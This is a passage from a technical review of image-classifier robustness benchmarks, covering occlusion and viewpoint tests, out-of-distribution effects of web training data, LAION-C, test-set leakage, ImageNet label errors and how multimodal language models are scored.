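| Swin-B with Mixup | 94.0 | 83.7 | 77.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 69.6 | 58.7 |
| CompositionalNet | 67.9 | 54.3 | 44.0 |

Swin-B lost 17 points, but people lost nearly 15, so most of its loss isn't evidence of a weakness specific to machines. At the highest level of occlusion, Swin-B scored 2.8 points lower than people, a difference of about five pictures out of 184, which could easily be chance. CompositionalNet, designed specifically to handle occlusion, did worst of all the networks.

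The near-tie may overstate the models' ability relative to people's. The researchers excluded blurred and tiny pictures, setting the cut-offs so that the best models would score about 90% on fully visible objects. This helps to isolate the effect of occlusion, but it also removed pictures that may have been harder for models than for people.

Fences, grids and leaves are a clearer problem. They cover an object with many small pieces instead of one large one, which Kassaw and colleagues call diffuse occlusion. With 70% to 90% of the object covered, Swin trailed people by about 9 points more on grids and lines than on solid boxes. In a second test, patterns with pieces up to 4 pixels wide hurt Swin more, relative to people, than patterns with larger pieces. Swin begins by dividing a picture into patches of 4 by 4 pixels, and a fine pattern disrupts nearly all of them, whereas a large occluder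 leaves many uncovered. Only five people took part in each experiment, and the patterns were artificial, so the size of the effect on real fences is uncertain.

The newer *Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses questions instead of classification to measure how well multimodal language models understand scenes in which one object hides another. The researchers built 1,365 images by combining layers and tested 22 models. All the representative models they chose performed significantly worse than people overall, and neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning closed the gap. These results are evidence more about spatial understanding than about naming partly hidden objects.

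### Compared with style and background

Whether unusual viewpoints and occlusion are harder for models than changes in style depends on whether difficulty is measured by the raw drop in performance or by the gap between models and people. Most of the models that Ollikka and colleagues tested do much worse than people on objects in unusual poses, because people make almost no mistakes when given enough time. Occlusion causes large raw drops, including the largest of any property in OOD-CV-v2, but people also find hidden objects harder to recognize. In IRUO, the gap between the best network and people is almost zero for ordinary occluders and moderate for diffuse patterns.

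The viewpoint gap does not seem harder to close than the style gap. MetaCLIP and OpenAI's CLIP both have ViT-L/14 versions, which differ mainly in their training. In Ruan and colleagues' 2024 results, MetaCLIP makes 43% fewer errors than OpenAI's model on ImageNet-V and 38% fewer on ImageNet-V+, compared with 33% fewer on ImageNet-R and 23% fewer on ImageNet-Sketch. OpenAI's model, which is older than ImageNet-V, scored 60.3% on it. The finding that no classifier reached 50% therefore held for the ImageNet-trained networks in the original test, but not for foundation vision models.

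The effects of viewpoint and background are harder to compare, because the background tests use different objects and choose their pictures differently. CLIP ViT-L/14 drops 28 points on ImageNet-V+ in a matched comparison and 15 points on CounterAnimal, but each viewpoint in ImageNet-V+ was optimised by a program, while the backgrounds in CounterAnimal were chosen only by kind. In PUG's renderings, which were made without searching for failures, CLIP still scored about 7 points lower on objects tipped sideways than on objects in new settings.

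Researchers can also repeat a viewpoint search on each new model, which they cannot do with a fixed collection of sketches. Even after training on adversarial viewpoints, the ViT-B/16 failed on 17% of the pictures in a new GMVFool search.

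## What is out of distribution for a model trained on the web

An image is out of distribution for a model if it differs from the images in the model's training data. A sketch of a dog is out of distribution for a classifier trained on ImageNet, which contains hardly any drawings, but it may not be for CLIP. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimates that drawings, paintings and other renditions make up at least 7.9% of LAION-200M, a version of the LAION web collection with duplicates removed. That is about 16 million images, twelve times as many as ImageNet's training set.

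For a model trained on web data, "out of distribution" can mean at least three things:

- Absent from training: no training image has the property being tested.
- Rare in training: a few training images have it.
- Different from ImageNet: the image would be new to an ImageNet classifier, whatever the tested model has seen.

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch differ from ImageNet by design, but renditions are not very rare in LAION. When developers keep their training data private, outsiders cannot check whether it contains such images. Whether an image is out of distribution can also change between stages of training, so *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) defines the term separately for each stage. If a developer pretrains CLIP on web images and then fine-tunes it on ImageNet, a sketch is out of distribution only for the fine-tuning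 stage.

"Absent from the training set" can mean that the set lacks one particular picture, a whole style, or a combination of style and subject, such as sketches of dogs. Researchers have studied each case by controlling what goes into CLIP's training data.

### Removing the most similar images

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* examines whether CLIP does well on the older robustness benchmarks because LAION contains images very similar to the test images. It measures how similar two images are by the cosine similarity of their CLIP image embeddings. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified about 35% of test sketches whose nearest training image was quite different (similarity 0.38), and up to 69% of those with a near-copy in the training data.

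This correlation could have another cause, since an odd sketch with no close match may simply be harder. The researchers therefore changed the training data:

1. They added ImageNet's training photographs to LAION-200M, with captions such as "a photo of a dog".
2. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training photograph.
3. They removed every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that photograph was.
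4. They trained a small CLIP model from scratch on the rest.

Removing 8.3 million images, about 4% of CLIP's training data, left a training set no closer to any test sketch than ImageNet is. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP would score about 14%, so the most similar images explain roughly 5 of CLIP's 36 extra points. Doing the same for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%, and for the other test sets it made almost no difference.

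So CLIP does not depend mainly on near-copies of the test images. But the method removes only images that closely match a particular test image, so many other drawings remain. Mayilvahanan and colleagues later found that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the version filtered against all six test sets.

### Removing a whole style

For the follow-up, Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried to remove every rendition. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mostly according to whether fine texture was visible, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They set a strict threshold, so that about 98% of the images accepted as natural were natural. This left 57 million images, which they call LAION-Natural. They also cleaned the test sets, because several, including ImageNet-R, had at least 5% of their images in the wrong group.

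They then trained the same small CLIP model on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives its average accuracy in per cent on the cleaned test sets.

| Training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| LAION-Natural, with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half. Putting them back restored the lost accuracy (last row), so the strict filter is unlikely to have damaged the data in some other way. The ratio between the first two rows was stable for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to hold for larger sets, but nobody has run the experiment with the billions of images that models now train on.

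"In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization" concludes that training on web data gives only an illusion of generalisation, which seems a little strong. The model trained on LAION-Natural still recognised far more renditions than chance would allow, and models that had seen more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. What CLIP learns from photographs carries over to drawings, but much less than its benchmark scores had suggested.

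The two experiments are compatible. Removing the drawings that most resemble the test images lowers CLIP's performance only slightly, because CLIP can still learn the style from millions of other drawings.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) studied cases between full exposure and none in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They trained CLIP models on photographs plus chosen styles and tested them on sketches. A model that had seen almost only photographs scored 19.5%. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. A model that had also seen sketches of the tested classes scored 44.3%, so over two fifths of the gain came without adding any sketches. The same approach failed on Quickdraw, a set of very simple doodles.

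Adding sketches of other classes to the training data lowered accuracy slightly, to 28.1%, when those classes were among the possible answers in the test, and raised it to 36.9% when they were not. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a shortcut, classifying any sketch as one of the classes it had seen sketched, so training on sketches of some classes can mislead it about sketches of others.

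### Six distortions meant to be new

Few groups can retrain CLIP for every test, so *LAION-C*, from researchers in Tübingen and at Google DeepMind, uses images designed to be unfamiliar to existing models. It is meant to replace ImageNet-C, whose noise, blur and weather effects are common on the web. LAION-C applies six distortions at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs in 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, for a total of 131,040 images.

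| Distortion | What happens to the photograph |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | Patches of other photographs with a similar average colour replace small tiles |
| Glitched | Blocks slide sideways and the colour channels separate |
| Vertical lines | Short line segments in the local average colour replace the picture |
| Geometric shapes | 150 to 1,000 circles, squares, stars and other shapes cover it |
| Stickers | 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs cover it |
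| Luminance checkerboard | Alternate cells of a grid become much lighter or darker |

LAION-C's builders give three reasons to think that its images are further from LAION than ImageNet-C's are. They easily found images resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions by searching LAION for the corruptions' names. Models score lower on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of two collections' feature vectors, is about 70 between LAION and LAION-C but about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

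Of these, the distance is the best evidence that LAION-C is out of distribution. Low scores are weak evidence because the builders tuned the distortion strengths until either people or a vision transformer did no better than guessing at the highest level. The stickers, for example, hide 66% of the object at the lowest strength and 92% at the highest, which would make it hard to recognize even for a model that had seen many such pictures. The distance is an average, so it cannot rule out that LAION contains some such images. Photographic mosaics and glitch art are established genres, and the builders based their glitch effect on a public program. Images like those in LAION-C are probably rare in the training data rather than absent from it.

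To check that the distortions leave enough information to recognise the objects, the researchers also fine-tuned a large CLIP-based classifier on more than 336,000 distorted photographs from ImageNet's training set. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics, from 51% to 94% on vertical lines and from 25% to 67% on stickers. This also shows how quickly LAION-C would lose its value if similar pictures entered training sets, and the researchers ask developers not to train on it.

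### Models against people

Nineteen students took part in the human experiment, in a dark room with a chin rest to keep their distance from the screen constant. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They practised on other distortions so that they could not learn the test distortions beforehand. Each student classified 600 pictures, for 11,400 answers in all, and earned bonuses for accuracy.

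The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five strengths. Guessing would score about 6. EVA and EVA-02 are large vision transformers that learned by filling in hidden parts of images and then trained on ImageNet's labels.

| Viewer | All six | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Shapes | Stickers | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA, giant | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 97.2 |
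| EVA-02, large | 66.8 | 53.6 | 78.2 | 58.2 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 93.6 |
| OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, fine-tuned | 57.8 | 52.6 | 68.2 | 49.8 | 55.4 | 22.4 | 98.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 84.4 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 63.4 |
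| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 53.1 |

The best models beat the best people overall. Each student apparently saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" score of 55.2% averages the top student score on each distortion. That makes the comparison harder for the models, but EVA still scores 12 points higher.

EVA-02's whole lead over the best people comes from shapes, stickers and the checkerboard. On the other three distortions, EVA-02 averages 63.3% and the best people 64.0%. The builders suspect that models recognize many heavily covered objects from scraps of background, such as water around a hidden boat. If so, the high scores on shapes and stickers partly reflect the reliance on backgrounds that CounterAnimal treats as a fault. Retesting the models with the objects completely hidden would show how much they can guess from the background alone.

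Training may have helped in two other ways. The vision models had all trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and LAION-C's pictures come from the same collection, so the models may have learned which backgrounds go with which objects. EVA's pretraining task also resembles recognising a partly covered object. But the pretraining task can't be the whole explanation, because BEiT v2, which was pretrained in a similar way, scored 43.8% on stickers and only 11.8% on shapes.

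GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher than the average person but lower than the best person. Both models gave one-word answers and were tested on a sample of 100 photographs per class. When they made mistakes on stickers, they often named something in the stickers instead of the larger image.

The error consistency between people and models was at most about 0.45, and the builders conclude that models rely on different strategies. It is hard to say how low that is, because only one person saw each picture, so nobody can calculate how well people agree with one another. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, argue that such a baseline is essential. They also point out that "out of distribution" has no clear meaning for people, who have no fixed training set. Their substitute measures how far a distortion lowers human accuracy:

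Δ = (m_d − m_u) / s_u

Here m_d and m_u are people's average accuracies on distorted and undistorted pictures, both on the logit scale, and s_u is the standard deviation on undistorted ones. In an older dataset with 65 combinations of distortion and strength, people did no better than chance on 11, and at such extremes their mistakes no longer matched. Comparing a model's errors with people's under those conditions is therefore weak evidence of whether the model sees as people do. LAION-C's highest strengths probably include some such conditions.

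### Unfamiliar images or realistic ones

The LAION-C paper acknowledges that its images are highly artificial. It argues that a test of generalisation has to use images unlike the training data, since a model that recognises a sketch may just have seen a lot of sketches. The experiments with LAION-Natural support this argument.

The opposing view is that a model's performance on artificially distorted images is a poor predictor of its performance in use. The best evidence for this view is that Taori and colleagues found only a weak link between robustness to artificial changes and robustness on unmodified photographs. Training on larger and more varied data was the only technique that helped with several natural shifts, and even that did not always work. However, the 204 models they tested date from 2020 or earlier, and the distortions were ordinary ones such as noise and blur.

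Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, using both artificial corruptions and real photographs taken at night or in rain, snow and fog. Average scores on the two correlated at 0.76. Correlations for individual conditions varied, with 0.87 for snow, 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between artificial brightness changes and real night scenes. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better (0.68) than artificial fog did.

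These results conflict less than they seem to. Taori and colleagues compare effective robustness, while Agnihotri and colleagues compare raw scores, and a better network tends to do better on both kinds of picture. The odd result for frost suggests that much of the correlation comes from this general quality, more than from any resemblance between the artificial and real conditions. Neither study shows whether a high score on LAION-C predicts anything outside LAION-C. Across 40 models, LAION-C's ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.66 with ImageNet-C's, so the two benchmarks rank about five in six pairs of models in the same order.

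The best test depends on what one wants to know. ImageNet-R is a fair test for someone choosing a model to sort drawings, even though the model has trained on drawings. Someone worried about conditions that nobody has thought of needs unfamiliar images, but six distortions are a small sample of those. Mayilvahanan and colleagues withheld a real style from training, which makes the test images both unfamiliar and realistic. This seems to be the best test of generalisation, but it requires training a new model, so it cannot be used on the finished models that people want to compare.

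Common distortions still matter too. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edit, including JPEG compression and brightness changes. The edits changed the models' image vectors enough to lower accuracy on downstream tasks. Training on images with a kind of distortion evidently does not guarantee that a model will be robust to it.

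### Benchmark images in later training sets

A test image can also be familiar to a model because the training set includes the benchmark or the website the image came from. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* counts the test images that have a near-copy in LAION-400M, a 2021 dataset of web images.

| Test set | Images | With a near-copy in LAION-400M |
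|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 1,553 (3.1%) |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 297 (1.0%) |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 24 (0.2%) |
| ImageNet validation | 50,000 | 70 (0.1%) |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 5 (0.1%) |
| ObjectNet (overlap) | 18,574 | 0 |

Photographers took ObjectNet's pictures specifically for the benchmark, so it makes sense that no copies turned up in LAION. ImageNet-Sketch's images came from the web, and the copies in LAION may come from the original websites rather than the benchmark. Either way, the copies can have added only about 0.6 points to the overall score, because accuracy is at most 69% on sketches with a near-copy, against about 49% on the whole set.

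There seem to be no counts of how many test images from the benchmarks built since 2022 appear in training data. LAION-400M is older than all of these benchmarks, and the training data of most current models are private. The risk of overlap differs by benchmark. ImageNet-Hard reuses pictures that have been online for years, while ImageNet-D's generated images did not exist before 2024. But all of these sets are now public, so a later crawl could collect their images and labels.

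Leakage is hard to measure even with access to the training data. Xu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, searched a large collection of medical images for close matches to the public test set SLAKE. The search found matches for 19.8% of the test images using one image network and 4.2% using another, and a close match may only mean that two pictures came from the same source. Without the data, researchers have to infer leakage from a model's behaviour. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) deliberately trained open models on test questions and found that earlier detection methods missed the leak or gave inconsistent results. Its own method, which tests models on altered versions of the questions, detected the leak consistently.

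## How wrong and ambiguous labels limit the possible score

Leaked test images can make a model's score too high. Faulty labels can make it too low, because a model that recognises the object still loses the point if the benchmark expects a different answer. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, give examples of four problems:

- Wrong label: the class "tiger cat" is meant for striped domestic cats, but many of its photographs show tigers, which have their own class.
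- Several correct labels: one photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows objects from at least 11 other classes, including a keyboard, a desk and a printer.
- Overlapping classes: "laptop" and "notebook computer" are separate classes, although people now use the words interchangeably.
- Too little information: an expert could not decide what 30% of the validation photographs labelled "mink" show. In one, the animal's identifying features are hidden, and it could be a marten.

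Many of these problems come from the way ImageNet's builders collected labels. They searched the web for each class name and asked crowd workers whether each picture showed that class. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that the workers judged each proposed label on its own and were told to ignore other objects. A worker who sees only the word "quill" may accept a picture of a feather boa, although "feather boa" is also an ImageNet class. The same mistakes therefore tend to repeat. Of the 50 validation photographs labelled "black-footed ferret", one shows that species and 40 show domestic ferrets, for which ImageNet has no class.

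### The label ceiling

Both wrong and ambiguous labels lower the label ceiling, the highest score a perfect recogniser could expect. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's images have wrong labels and another 10% have two equally good labels, of which the benchmark accepts one. A perfect recogniser gets the other 85% right, scores nothing on the mislabelled images, and picks the accepted label half the time on the ambiguous ones:

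85% + ½ × 10% = 90%

More generally,

ceiling = q₁ + q₂/2 + q₃/3 + …

where q₁ is the share of images with one good label, q₂ the share with two, and so on, counting only images for which the benchmark's own label is one of the good ones. A laptop has two good labels if "notebook" is also a class. If an image does not show enough to decide, the recogniser can only guess the likeliest class, and the image adds the probability that this guess is right.

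Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, which provides the most complete data for estimating the highest possible score. About 57% of the photographs show one ImageNet class and have the right label. Another 31% show several classes, including the labelled one, and the remaining 12% have a wrong label. A perfect recogniser that chose at random among the classes present would score roughly 69%. If it always happened to choose the labelled one, it would score 88%.

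EVA-02, a vision transformer that outscored people on LAION-C, scores 90.7% against the original labels. If the new annotations are right, it can beat a perfect recogniser only by giving wrong answers that match wrong labels. The annotators found no ImageNet object in 1,886 of the photographs. The published accuracies imply that EVA-02 gave the original label for about 75% of these, and GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model, for about 40%. EVA-02 trained on ImageNet's labels, so it has probably learned errors in them, such as domestic ferrets labelled as black-footed ferrets.

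Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) had already found this in *Are we done with ImageNet?* by testing individual classes. They calculated how often a recogniser would match the original label if it picked at random among the correct ones. For "desktop computer" it would match 29.9% of the time, because most such pictures also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Noisy Student, a version of EfficientNet, scored 71.1%. The ceiling therefore applies to a recogniser that can identify the objects in a picture but cannot predict which one the labellers tended to choose. A model trained on the same kind of labels can exceed the ceiling by learning those tendencies, without being better at recognising objects.

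### What the relabelling studies found

Beyer and colleagues had a group of models suggest labels for each validation photograph. If all the models agreed with the original label, the team kept it without a check. Five crowd workers judged each of the other 24,889 photographs, seeing up to eight candidate labels at once so that they could compare them. The resulting labels are called ReaL. The process left 3,163 photographs with no acceptable label, and the original label was acceptable for 90.0% of the rest. By these figures, 15.7% of the original labels were wrong.

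In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm based on a ResNet-50's predictions to flag 5,440 ImageNet validation photographs as possibly mislabeled. Five crowd workers checked each flagged photograph, and they confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the validation set. This count excludes errors in unflagged photographs. When experts reviewed a sample of both groups, they found problems with 16% of the unflagged photographs, which suggests a total closer to 20%.

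That 20% includes photographs whose original label is correct but not the only correct one. Without them, the experts' figures give roughly 9%, closer to the other estimates.

Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators on groups of related classes and had them draw a box around every ImageNet object that a viewer would notice immediately. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including those of the 3.8% of photographs that show no ImageNet class, and that a third of photographs show several classes. Kisel reported an earlier round on 625 classes, in which about 5% of photographs had no correct class and 40% had several. The annotators could see suggestions from models, which may have influenced them, and a second pass over the images is still under way.

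Expertise matters most for animal labels. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) cites a review with ecologists of 13,450 photographs, mostly of wild animals. In that review, 12% of labels were wrong overall, but more than 90% were wrong in some classes.

The studies often disagree about individual photographs. Kisel and colleagues compared the earlier relabellings and found that 57% of the validation set had been reviewed by more than one study, but that all of those studies' reviewers gave identical labels for only 33% of the set. The highest score that ImageNet's labels allow is therefore uncertain by at least several percentage points, even after more than five years of work on the question.

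### How corrected labels change the rankings

The next table shows how Volkov and colleagues' corrections change top-1 accuracy, in per cent. The first two columns cover the 48,114 photographs that show at least one ImageNet class. The last column covers 2,763 photographs that show a single class but were originally mislabelled, scored using their corrected labels.

| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels | Mislabelled photographs |
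|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 35.6 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 36.7 |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 86.7 | 89.0 | 42.6 |
| DINOv3 | 86.5 | 87.7 | 35.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5 | 77.6 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0 | 77.0 | 45.7 |

Corrected scoring accepts any class in the picture, so scores should rise somewhat. EVA-02 hardly gains because it also loses the credit it had received for matching wrong labels. SigLIP 2, which was not trained on ImageNet's labels, overtakes EfficientNetV2, which was. The two multimodal language models gain the most but remain far behind, partly because a program must match their free-text answers to class names. They lead on the mislabelled photographs, though that lead may be slightly inflated because the annotators' second pass used suggestions from multimodal language models.

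Northcutt and colleagues found a larger reversal on the 1,428 photographs for which workers agreed on a different label. Among 34 models, NASNet, a large network, fell from first place to 29th, and ResNet-18, a small one, rose from last to first. The overall ranking, however, stayed essentially unchanged after the corrections. The researchers suggest that larger models learn the labellers' systematic mistakes more thoroughly, which fits EVA-02's results. But the test also favours small ResNets, because the corrected labels were suggestions based on a ResNet-50's predictions. A model that resembles ResNet-50 was therefore likely to match them.

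Guo's corrections to the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard also left about 96% of pairs among 103 models in the same order.

### Why selecting failures concentrates bad labels

In the earlier worked example, keeping only the images a surrogate model got wrong raised the share of wrong labels from 2% to 10%, because the surrogate erred on a fifth of the pool. If a better surrogate erred on only 4% of the pool, the share would be 50%. The better model recognises more of the correctly labelled images, so fewer of them are selected, but it still fails on every mislabelled image.

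Guo measured this on ImageNet's validation photographs with 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels, and used Volkov and colleagues' annotations to decide which labels were wrong.

| Photographs kept | Number | Wrong labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 11 |
| Those one ResNet-50 gets wrong | about 12,000 | 28 |
| Those at least 40 of 66 models get wrong | 7,303 | 38 |
| Those at least 50 of 66 models get wrong | 5,735 | 42 |
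| Those all 66 models get wrong | 1,892 | 61 |

Each time a stricter filter halved the number of photographs, the share of wrong labels grew by a factor of about 1.4. The share would double in the invented example, but it grew more slowly here because real models match some of the wrong labels. For about 21% of the wrongly labelled photographs, none of the 66 models matched the label, compared with 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones. More accurate models also had a larger share of wrong labels among their errors, from 18% for AlexNet to 42% for the most accurate of the 66. Today's stronger surrogates are therefore likely to select more bad labels than the ResNet-50 used to build ImageNet-A did.

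Few of the photographs whose labels none of the 66 models predicted were what a benchmark builder would want. Besides the 61% with wrong labels, 26% had a correct label but showed several classes. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled class. Guo also ranked photographs by the models' average confidence in the label, a common way to search for labelling errors, and took the same number with the lowest confidence. Of those, 58% had wrong labels, so selecting the photographs that every model gets wrong finds label errors about as well as a method designed to find them.

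### Audits of the harder image sets

Few of the harder sets have had their labels thoroughly checked. The table gives the best available estimates. "At least" marks an indirect estimate by Volkov and colleagues, and the other figures come from Guo.

| Benchmark | Basis | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | People relabelled all 10,000 images | 12% |
| ImageNet-A | One annotator decided on 140 images | 10% |
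| ImageNet-Hard | Relabelling of the ImageNet half, one annotator for a sample of the rest | 36% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Agreement between two models | at least 5.6% |
| ObjectNet | Agreement between two models | at least 2.3% |
| CounterAnimal | Agreement between two models | at least 2.2% |
| ImageNet-R | Agreement between two models | at least 1.5% |
| ImageNet-D | No independent audit | unknown |

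Volkov and colleagues based their indirect estimates on the pictures to which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer. On ImageNet photographs from the same classes as ImageNet-A, this shared answer was wrong 2.6% of the time. On ImageNet-A, it conflicted with the label 14.8% of the time. They attribute the difference, 433 pictures, to wrong labels. This assumes that the two models are no more likely to share a mistake on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet, which is doubtful for pictures chosen because they misled a network. The method also counts a picture as mislabelled if both models name a second object that is also present, but it misses every wrong label on which the models disagree, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

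Guo's annotator looked at 200 ImageNet-A images without seeing any model's answers, could decide on 140, and judged 10% of those labels wrong, with an uncertainty range of 5% to 16%. That is about the same share as in ImageNet, even though ImageNet-A was selected with a ResNet-50 filter. The final check by graduate students probably explains this. When Guo applied a version of the filter to ordinary ImageNet photographs without a human check, the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5% to 24%. Perception Encoder scores 92.6% on ImageNet-A, which suggests that the true share of wrong labels is in the lower part of the annotator's range, unless the model's answers match some of the wrong labels.

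The same audit suggests that such checks should not be left to AI. Guo also had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judge the ImageNet-A labels, counting a label as wrong only if both models marked it wrong. This caught one of the 14 labels that the annotator had rejected, compared with about two thirds of the rejected labels in the part of ImageNet-Hard that does not come from ImageNet.

ImageNet-Hard has the worst labels, with an estimated 36% wrong. This estimate combines the 32% already measured for its ImageNet half with the annotator's 41% for the rest, and it rises to 44% after a correction for wrong labels that the annotator probably missed. The highest possible score would then be about 56% to 64%, or lower if the benchmark accepts only one of several good answers for some images. The best of Guo's 103 models scores 42.2% on the full set.

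Wrong labels are no more common in ImageNet-V2 than in ImageNet, where the ReaL relabelling found 15.7%. ImageNet-V2 was relabelled using much the same procedure. But *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of models' lower accuracy on ImageNet-V2 to a higher share of pictures with several valid labels. Engstrom and colleagues offer a different explanation, statistical bias, though both could contribute.

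The highest possible score on ImageNet-D is unknown, because nobody seems to have relabelled the released images without knowing the intended answers. The highest possible scores on ObjectNet and on rendered sets such as ImageNet-V+ are also unknown, because some correctly labelled objects may be unrecognisable.

### Whether the remaining errors are real mistakes

Wrong labels are concentrated among the images that models fail on, so the remaining errors of strong models could be mostly label noise. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) tested this in *When does dough become a bagel?* by reviewing all 676 apparent mistakes that a 3-billion-parameter vision transformer made on 20,000 ImageNet photographs. Experts had already given these photographs multiple labels, and the model's accuracy with those labels was 96.3%.

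A panel of five researchers looked up unfamiliar species and objects, and discussed new answers on which they disagreed. They judged that 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes were not clear mistakes, because the model's answer was right or defensible or the label was faulty. The other 378 were real. About 41% of these were "major", meaning obviously wrong to someone who knows the classes, such as calling a tray of dough a jigsaw puzzle. Major mistakes affected less than 1% of the photographs. The other real mistakes were subtler, such as confusing two breeds of large white dog.

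This review could only raise the model's score, because the panel did not look for photographs where the model had matched a wrong label. Volkov and colleagues' annotations cover those photographs too. EVA-02 made about 4,640 apparent errors on the validation set. In about 1,390 of them, the label was right and EVA-02 named nothing that the annotators had found in the picture. In at least 1,860 others, EVA-02 named something that was there or the picture contained no ImageNet object. The published figures do not settle the rest, so between 30% and 60% of the apparent errors were real mistakes. EVA-02 also matched at least 2,790 wrong labels, nearly half of those in the set. Label noise therefore hides about as many of its mistakes as it falsely adds, so its accuracy barely changed after the correction.

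People also make many of the real mistakes. In Vasudevan and colleagues' review, 78% of these mistakes involved confusing similar things, often species or breeds. Greedy Soups, a second model they reviewed, scored 98.6% on 1,000 photographs that people had also classified, while the best person in Shankar and colleagues' study scored 97.4%. On objects alone, excluding animals and plants, that person scored 99.0% and the model 98.8%.

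Vasudevan and colleagues built ImageNet-M to give future models a test without disputed answers. It consists of 68 photographs on which at least three of four strong models had made major mistakes. Those four models scored low because their mistakes determined which photographs were included, but a fine-tuned version of CoCa that wasn't used in the selection got 42 of the 68 right. With so few photographs, a difference of several points between two models means little.

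Guo's larger version of the same idea starts with the 5,735 photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong. It keeps the 444 for which both ReaL and Volkov and colleagues' annotators confirmed the original label and found no other class. Guo then tested 36 models that were not used in the selection. They averaged 79% on the whole validation set, 22% on the 5,735 photographs and 44% on the 444. The best model reached 70% on the 444. Removing photographs with doubtful labels therefore doubled the average score, but those that remained were still much harder than ordinary ones.

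## Testing multimodal language models on fixed-label image sets

An ImageNet classifier always outputs one of 1,000 class names, but a multimodal language model writes free-form text. It may write "a small brown dog on a sofa" when the benchmark expects "Norfolk terrier". Researchers have to convert that text into a class before they can calculate accuracy, and the method they choose can change a model's score by more than many of the distribution shifts in these benchmarks do.

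### How researchers score a written answer

The method closest to ordinary classification puts all the class names in the prompt and asks for one of them. When Kisel did this with ImageNet's 1,000 names, some models often gave answers that were not on the list. These made up 0.9% of answers for InternVL3.5, 5.3% for GPT-4o, 10.5% for Qwen3-VL and 26.8% for LLaVA-OneVision. Marking them all wrong penalises a model for not following instructions, even if it recognised the object. Many older open models also could not process a prompt that long.

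A multiple-choice question with a few options, usually four, avoids both problems but makes the task much easier, because the list leaves out most of the wrong answers a model might have given.

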